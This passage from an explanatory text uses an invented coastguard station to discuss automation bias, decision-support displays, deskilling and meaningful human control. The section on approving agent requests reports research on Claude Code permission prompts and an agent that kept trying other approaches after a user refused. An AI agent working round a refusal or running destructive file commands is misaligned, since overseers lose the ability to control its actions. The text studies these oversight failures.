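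The same costs can be used to order the queue. A review saves the most, about 3 units, when an alert is 5% likely to be real, because launching and closing then cost the same. At 20% it saves only 1 unit. On a busy night the officer would therefore start with the alerts nearest 5% and leave the more likely ones to the fallback, as long as boats are available. But this order ignores how fast each crew's chances are falling. The officer should review an alert from a kayak in cold water before one with the same score from a yacht in a warm bay, so the station would have to add the cost of delay before relying on the ranking.

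## Designing what the person sees, and when

If the screen leads the coastguard officer to repeat the program's score, the station doesn't get the second judgement the officer is there to provide. A designer should therefore begin by considering the errors a screen can cause.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. The officer might close an alert that the program has labelled "loose beacon" although a ferry has just reported an upturned hull. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The officer might miss a beacon drifting out to sea because the program raised no flag and she never looked at the map.

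*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of about six points either way. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

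About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without it, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In another experiment, which did have a baseline, wrong advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026). The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

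In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a little more background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

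In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, the cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with about 18% for the other group. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they also volunteered for the study and took part three years later.

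Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful because the paper counts any unchanged answer as a rejection. It reports 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). Those 516 rounds therefore probably include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

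Neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, since participants never had a chance to act when the adviser gave no advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with or without an automated monitor. When the monitor failed to report an event, students who had the monitor responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had to watch the gauges themselves. Better-worded advice can't prevent this kind of error, so the screen has to give the officer a reason to look at the evidence when the program reports nothing.

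### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see an answer first tend to look for evidence that fits it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
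|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even long experience gives limited protection against wrong suggestions. They don't predict how many patients would be harmed, because wrong suggestions may be much rarer in a real clinic.

One remedy is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. But they also agreed less when the AI was right, found it less useful, and were less likely to ask a colleague about a disagreement, apparently because they were defending answers they had committed to.

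Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds with 199 people, who had to swap ingredients in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings, and cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A station that introduces such a step should therefore expect complaints, and some officers will click through it without thinking.

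Whether to ask the officer for a first judgement depends on who is right when she and the program disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 250 unclear alerts a month, and the officer is right on 25 of these. If there are only two possible answers, the program is right on the other 15. She therefore gets 25 right if she always keeps her answer and 15 if she always gives way. On drift forecasts, where the program is nearly always better, a first guess would only make her stubborn. At 30 seconds each, first judgements on all 250 alerts take only about two hours a month.

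### An answer, a probability or the evidence

A bare answer, such as "loose beacon", is quick to read, but the officer can't tell from it whether the case is strong or weak. A probability helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a green, amber or red rating for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped.

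The ratings were averaged across three language models from different developers. If all three share a blind spot, the light will be green on a wrong answer. A coastguard program would have the same problem with a new type of beacon, so the screen should show how many similar past alerts the probability is based on. Without that count, a measured risk of 7%, based on 3,000 similar alerts, would look the same as an ambiguous guess of 7% based on none.

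Showing several possible explanations is useful if they call for different actions. The same is true of the conformal lists that a program can use to decide when to defer. A long list takes time to read, so the screen can group explanations by the action the officer would take.

Explaining an AI's answer may not help people spot a wrong one, though designers often add explanations for that purpose. A fluent explanation can be just as easy to write for a wrong answer as for a right one. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged whether reviews were favourable or answered law-school entrance test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's answer with a confidence figure made them more accurate. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely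 to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping* notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, so the reasons shown with an answer should make it quicker to check. "The harbour office saw the boat at 21:40" is a better reason than "The boat is probably safe because the pattern is typical", because the officer can ring the harbour office to confirm the sighting.

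In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, in which the person suggests a hypothesis and the machine returns evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, contrasts this with the usual arrangement, which he calls "recommend and defend". Miller's design resembles the older programs that criticised a doctor's plan, but it also lets a person compare hypotheses before she has a plan. If the officer selects "loose beacon", she might see that the drift fits but that nobody has heard from the crew.

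Koon argues for this approach without testing it. In 2024 experiments by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and relied on the machine less. They were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. The design is also weak in rare emergencies, because an officer who doesn't think of a sinking boat won't ask about one. A program can compensate by always including the most dangerous explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

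### Showing what is missing

An empty box on a screen is ambiguous. A blank "radio contact" box may mean that nobody has called, that the crew didn't answer, or that the boat has no radio. An officer in a hurry may read all three as "no problem reported". Petrov's radar reports were ambiguous in the same way at first, because the radar could not yet have seen any missiles. A display should distinguish "looked and found nothing" from "could not have seen it yet" and "nobody has looked".

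When reports conflict, the screen should show each one with its source and time. If a skipper and a marina give different counts of the people aboard, for example, showing only the newer count hides the disagreement from the person deciding.

The way an uncertain quantity, such as a lifeboat's arrival time, is displayed affects how well people decide. Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. Some saw a single predicted time, and others saw 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time. People with the dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than people who saw a single time. They could count the dots that fell too early instead of interpreting a percentage. The dots take up more space than a number, and the method works only when somebody can estimate the range of likely times.

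### The ambiguous aircraft

The US Navy spent years on these problems after its cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. All 290 people aboard died (Air Power Development Centre, *Shoot Dont Shoot*, 2021). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military jets also used, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. The opposite mistake had killed dozens of sailors the year before, when the captain of another American ship, the *Stark*, judged an approaching aircraft harmless.

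*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why such aircraft are hard to identify. Officers would ideally use about twelve facts, and two or three are seldom enough to identify an aircraft. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, but many fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be aiming a weapon or may be slowing for a harmless reason. Failure to answer a radio warning is just as ambiguous, because the aircraft may not have a suitable radio.

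Changes over time are more informative than any single reading, but the displays on the *Vincennes* showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number. To notice a descent, an officer had to remember, for example, that an aircraft had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract its current altitude of 10,000, while watching several others. The team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, an investigating panel found that crew members had overlooked contrary evidence and given the captain faulty information.

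The computer had recorded the altitude correctly, so this was not automation bias. Hutchins and colleagues emphasize that the displays showed no history. The official inquiry also suspected stress and an unconscious distortion of data. Since five people made the same mistake, they probably expected an attack and saw what they expected, which a better display can only partly prevent.

Researchers in the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme first examined 14 real incidents. Officers had made 87% of their judgements about what was going on by recognizing a familiar pattern, as Klein's fire commanders did. For the rest, they had constructed a story to explain facts that didn't fit together. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the displays that designers built to support both ways of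 making judgements.

| Display | Contents | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | The aircraft's past altitude and distance, drawn against the range of its weapons and the ship's | Remembering and comparing numbers |
| Track summary | Current readings, with an arrow for climbing, level or descending | Mistaking a climb for a descent |
| Response manager | A timeline of planned actions, with those the team has taken | Forgetting what the team has done |
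| Priority buttons | The most critical aircraft in order, with a marker for new alerts | Fixing attention on one aircraft |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current assessment, unknown facts, and the assumptions it requires | Clinging to a first explanation |

The last display came closest to what Miller had proposed nearly thirty years earlier. To accept that an aircraft was a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. If he saw that assumption on the display, he might send a friendly aircraft to look. Unlike Miller's design, the display began with the computer's assessment.

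Eight experienced command teams tested an earlier version of the system in a simulator. Each team handled four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new displays and two without. With the displays, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end, when the threats had become more obvious. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They exchanged less of the basic sensor data by voice and asked fewer questions about speed and altitude.

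Teams issued warnings to roughly as many aircraft as before and illuminated roughly as many with radar. The share of their talk that concerned critical aircraft rose slightly, which could be chance. The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, but found the displays that were mostly text harder to use. They disliked a display that used coloured squares to compare an aircraft with known threats, and the designers dropped it.

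Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual displays. Officers used the quick, graphical ones most often. They also gave high ratings to the basis for assessment, which lists evidence for and against, for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the paper reports no count of such attacks with and without it. The tests therefore support showing history graphically and reducing the load on memory, but they do not establish whether a list of evidence would stop a crew from shooting down an airliner, the error that prompted the research.

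### When to interrupt

The TADMUS priority buttons signalled new alerts without covering the map, which suits information that can wait. Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan (2006) found that people interrupted in the middle of a task needed 3–27% more time for their main task and made twice as many errors as when the same interruptions came between tasks. People interrupted in the middle have to reconstruct what they were doing, so a coastguard program should normally wait to interrupt an officer until they have finished a phone call or recorded a decision.

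People need to see some information immediately, but forcing them to deal with it can also cause harm. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors dropped the prescription in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the group without the alert. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

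An interruption is justified when new information could change the officer's decision and waiting for a natural break would do more harm than breaking her concentration. A third position that fits what she already believes can appear on the map without an alert. A report that a crew member is missing should take over the screen, but she must still be able to order a launch without first closing a series of warnings.

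### Keeping alternatives alive

Even with a good display, people can settle on an explanation too early, so some organizations add a procedure. In Gary Klein's premortem, team members imagine that the plan has failed, and each writes down reasons why. This makes it easier to voice doubts, since everyone has been asked for them. Unlike the crystal ball exercise, which tests an assessment, the premortem tests a plan.

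Klein's 2007 article on the premortem cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The experiment studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by having 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The exercise takes too long for a live alert but could fit into a briefing before a regatta or a storm.

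Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for comparing possible explanations, for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. The table also shows which evidence fits every hypothesis, such as the owner's unanswered phone.

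Trials of this method have been discouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction in bias. An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found a reduction only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

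Counting marks may be part of the trouble, because it ignores how strong each item is. Suppose two facts turn up nine times in real emergencies for every ten times in false alarms, and a third turns up ten times as often in real emergencies. The table has two marks against an emergency and one against a false alarm. If the facts are independent, their combined effect on the odds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1,

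which strongly favours an emergency.

Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that simple arithmetic helped more than the method did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. A station with two officers on duty could average their separate estimates in seconds. The hypothesis table is still useful for finding the next question to ask, but the officer shouldn't choose an explanation by adding up its marks.

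### One coastguard screen

In the invented operations room, a yacht's beacon has been transmitting since 22:00 and the program has handed the alert to the officer. The left half of her screen shows a map. A line joins the beacon's three positions, each marked with its age and a circle showing its possible error. An arrow shows the wind direction. She can see, without comparing coordinates, that the beacon is moving downwind.

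The right half lists the facts. At first it shows only the first two columns of the table below, without a score or suggested explanation.

| Fact | Source and age | Share of real emergencies | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner hasn't answered three calls | Call log, 5 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| Berth is empty | Harbour office, 8 minutes | 90% | 30% |
| Beacon is moving downwind | Beacon, 2 minutes | 50% | 10% |
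| Radio contact with the yacht | Not tried | Unknown | Unknown |

Below the list, the officer picks the explanation she thinks most likely and the action she would take now. She chooses "loose beacon" and "keep checking". This takes a few seconds, and the buttons to call in the crew and to launch stay active throughout, so the step never delays a rescue.

Once she chooses, the program shows the other two columns, which come from past alerts whose outcomes the station followed up. It also gives one estimate for the whole combination of clues: "20% likely to be real; 8 of 40 similar alerts were." Unanswered calls are equally common in both columns. If she multiplied the ratios for the other two clues, 3 and 5, she would raise the starting odds from 1:19 to 15:19, a probability of 44%. But she would be counting much of the same clue twice, because a beacon at sea for any reason will often come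 with both an empty berth and a downwind drift.

Below her explanation, the screen shows that the drift fits a loose beacon, but that this explanation assumes the crew is safe, which nobody has confirmed. Beside it, the screen shows the most dangerous explanation still possible, a disabled or sinking boat, which fits the same facts. It highlights the radio row because an answer from the yacht could distinguish between the two explanations. She calls in the lifeboat's crew and asks a nearby ferry to try the radio.

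While she is on the phone, a fourth position appears on the map, further downwind, without a sound. If the ferry then reports an upturned hull, the report fills a band across the top of the screen, next to the launch button and her earlier choice of "loose beacon".

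## Keeping the person able to understand and intervene

The coastguard officer can see on a screen that a hull has overturned, but she controls what happens next only if she can act on this information. She needs enough time, information about the situation, the skill to use it, the authority to overrule the program, and at least one safe action to take. If she lacks any of these, she may count as a human in the loop and still be unable to change the outcome. The table shows how working at the invented station could unintentionally deprive her of each one.

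| Condition | How the officer loses it | How the loss shows | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The program closes an alert before she can finish a phone call. | She objects only when somebody has already rung the owner. | Alerts that stay open until she answers |
| Information | The program handles the routine alerts, and she stops following them. | Asked without warning, she can't say which boats are at sea. | Tasks that make her use the information, such as recording a first judgement |
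| Skill | The program plots every drift forecast. | Her own forecasts are slow and inaccurate. | Regular practice without the program |
| Authority | She has to justify overruling the program but not agreeing with it. | Her notes record doubts, but her decisions match the program's. | The right to overrule first and explain later |
| Safe action | She can only launch or close, and the lifeboat is already out. | She leaves the alert open and does nothing. | A holding step that is always available, such as asking a ship to look |

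Time is the easiest condition to check in advance. Suppose the program will close a low-scoring alert in two minutes unless the officer objects. She takes 20 seconds to notice the alert and a minute to read it, which leaves 40 seconds, but calling the owner takes three minutes. She can therefore object only using what is on the screen, most of which the program has already used. The station loses her private information, which was the main reason for having her there. A queue of alerts would shorten her time further, as it did for Waymo's remote workers.

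### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people tend to lose the ability to understand and intervene as machines improve. Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants with automatic controls, observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators must then do the hardest work without the easier work that used to prepare them for it.

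An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine run the process may perform like a beginner when she has to take over. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. If the process then behaves oddly, she may not be able to tell whether the cause is the fault or her own clumsy control.

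The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

People can't reliably supervise an automated system just by watching it. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect abnormal readings, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no reliable way to check those decisions as they happen.

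Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coastguard program that filled gaps in a beacon's track with estimated positions would break this rule, because the map would look normal long after the beacon had stopped transmitting.

Her remedies depend on how quickly trouble develops. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, well-practised manual responses can buy time. Operators could keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator. But a simulator can't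 reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need practice in solving problems as well as following procedures.

The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. This spending is hard to justify in a budget, since the training will appear to be for something that never happens. Bainbridge based the paper on earlier studies and reported no new experiment, but later researchers have tested several of its claims.

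### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens when people have to take over from a machine that has failed. Volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels of control, from no help to full automation. After the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Volunteers who had worked with more automation had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from working information out to passively receiving it.

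If they are right, giving the officer more data won't keep her ready, because she may see every position on the map without thinking about what it means. She needs to do something with the data. Asking her for a first judgement before showing the program's score makes her do this, and it also protects her from the program's mistakes.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber's follow-up with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), varied which parts of a simulated control task the computer did. Having the computer carry out decisions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well when it failed. This complicates the usual advice to automate actions before decisions. The coastguard program can page the lifeboat's crew on the officer's order, but she should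 sometimes page them herself so she can still do it when the program is down.

Recovery also takes time. Schwarz, in a paper on cars that hand control back to their drivers, cites data suggesting drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control after a high level of automation and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilize the car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40. A request to take over is therefore useful only if the car can stay safe on its own for that long.

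### Knowing how to switch it off

Even an alert person with plenty of time has to know which control to use. In slides for a 2017 talk, Missy Cummings reported that 20 Boeing 737 pilots had been asked to name the three ways to disengage approach mode, the autopilot setting that guides an aircraft down towards the runway.

| Methods the pilot could name | Pilots |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One | 7 |
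| Two | 3 |
| All three | 3 |

On average, the pilots knew 1.1 of the three methods. More worryingly, 14 of the 20 named a method that doesn't exist. A pilot who knows she has forgotten can look for help or try another way to regain control, but one who trusts an imaginary method may waste seconds waiting for it to work.

The slides omit who chose the pilots and how they were questioned, so the figures can't support an estimate for all pilots of the 737. Pilots who can't name a method from memory may also still use it correctly in a cockpit, where the controls may prompt the right action. Still, the test is easy to run and copy. A station could ask each officer, without warning, to reopen a closed alert or stop an automatic launch, and record how long it takes and what the officer tries first. The designer should probably change any button that several officers reach for by mistake.

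### The colonoscopy study

The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths inside the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the video. The centres used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

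Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as another possible cause. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

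Budzyń and colleagues had listed the rise in numbers among their study's limitations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients may have differed too. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the drop almost unchanged, but could not account for unrecorded differences.

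In the later period, doctors working with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. This is a reason to interpret the study cautiously, because trials generally find that such systems raise detection. A busier schedule, a change in patients, or doctors searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off could have lowered both later figures. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% may itself be due to chance.

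In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skills. If a tool reliably looks for growths, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The study didn't measure how the doctors divided their attention. It found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

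A Norwegian trial has since tested whether any loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
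|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a temporary drop in attention better than a loss of ability. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest lasting loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

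The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, whose researchers describe it as a source of hypotheses. That study doesn't establish that AI made these doctors less skilled. But a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause was lost skill or inattention, so a hospital has reason to act before researchers settle the question. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. A coastguard station could do both by having officers judge a sample of alerts each week without the program's score.

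### Approving request after request

Software agents provide a test of whether repeated approval keeps people in control. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

This figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading. A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer, if 3% of requests deserved refusal, or from someone who refused 3% at random. To distinguish careful review from habit, the researchers hired 1,053 testers for what they described as a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

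An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so using both together in this experiment would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify replacing most of the requests with the automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had no projects of their own to lose and little private information about what a command might destroy. If the testers who got through 50 requests were hastier to begin with, fatigue explains only part of the decline. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but even if the real refusal rate were three times the measured 13.6%, people would still approve most dangerous commands.

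*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

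*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they have a deadline. A company that relaxed its controls because users kept approving could be treating tired users' approvals as consent to less oversight.

Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but they show that people engage with a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval of whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. Another is a sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent can run commands without asking, which Anthropic says cut requests for approval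 by 84%. A sandbox works only if somebody has set its boundaries correctly, and a person who approves a plan doesn't see what each command will do.

The coastguard station would face the same trade-off if it made the officer confirm every closure in the low band, which contains seven real alerts a month. If she caught these as rarely as the tired testers caught dangerous commands, she would click 700 times a month and catch about one real alert every three months. She would do more good by properly investigating a random sample.

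### Refusals that work

A person has authority over a system only if their refusal changes what it does. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. The agent may have treated each refusal as a ban on one command, when the practitioner meant to stop the whole attempt. A designer can prevent this misunderstanding by offering separate buttons for "not this way" and "not at all", and by making "not at all" stop the task.

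People may also go along with the program because refusing would cause them too much trouble. If a manager questions officers whenever they disagree with the program, but never when they agree, they will learn to agree. The station can detect this by asking officers privately what they think of a sample of alerts and comparing their answers with their recorded decisions. If the two often differ, more training won't help, because the officers already know what they would rather do.

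Finally, stopping has to be safe, which it wasn't for the driverless taxis at San Francisco's dark junctions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings where recovery would be difficult. In the operations room, closing an alert may not be as easy to reverse as paging the crew, so the interface should make closing an alert harder to do.

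### Meaningful human control

The five conditions concern one officer at one moment. Philosophers have asked more broadly whether a whole system of people and machines remains under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier who merely pressed a button when a light came on would count as in control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two requirements.

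- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If the reasons or facts were different, the system would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for them.

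Suppose the station's managers want alerts from cold water to take priority, but the program ignores water temperature. The program fails the tracking requirement, even if an officer clicks "confirm". Now suppose the supplier knows that the program is unreliable for new beacons but doesn't tell the station. Nobody meets both parts of the tracing requirement, because the officer accepts responsibility for her decisions without knowing about the weakness, and the supplier knows about it but thinks the decisions are the station's responsibility.

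On this account, a person in the loop is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. An automatic brake that reliably does what its designers and drivers would want can be under meaningful human control even though nobody approves each stop. This is helpful when events happen too fast for anyone to judge.

Tracking is harder to apply when people disagree. If one lifeboat has to serve two alerts, the coxswain's concern for her crew may conflict with the managers' priorities, and the tracking requirement doesn't determine whose reasons the program should follow. Neither requirement sets a threshold for meeting it. Designers can use both requirements to find gaps between people's intentions and a program's behaviour, but they still need the more concrete conditions to decide whether an officer can intervene at 22:20 on a particular night.

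### Blame for the nearest person

The person nearest the machine may take the blame for a failure even when they had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

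One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. Much of the public explanation then centred on their errors, although the panel had misled them. She makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447.

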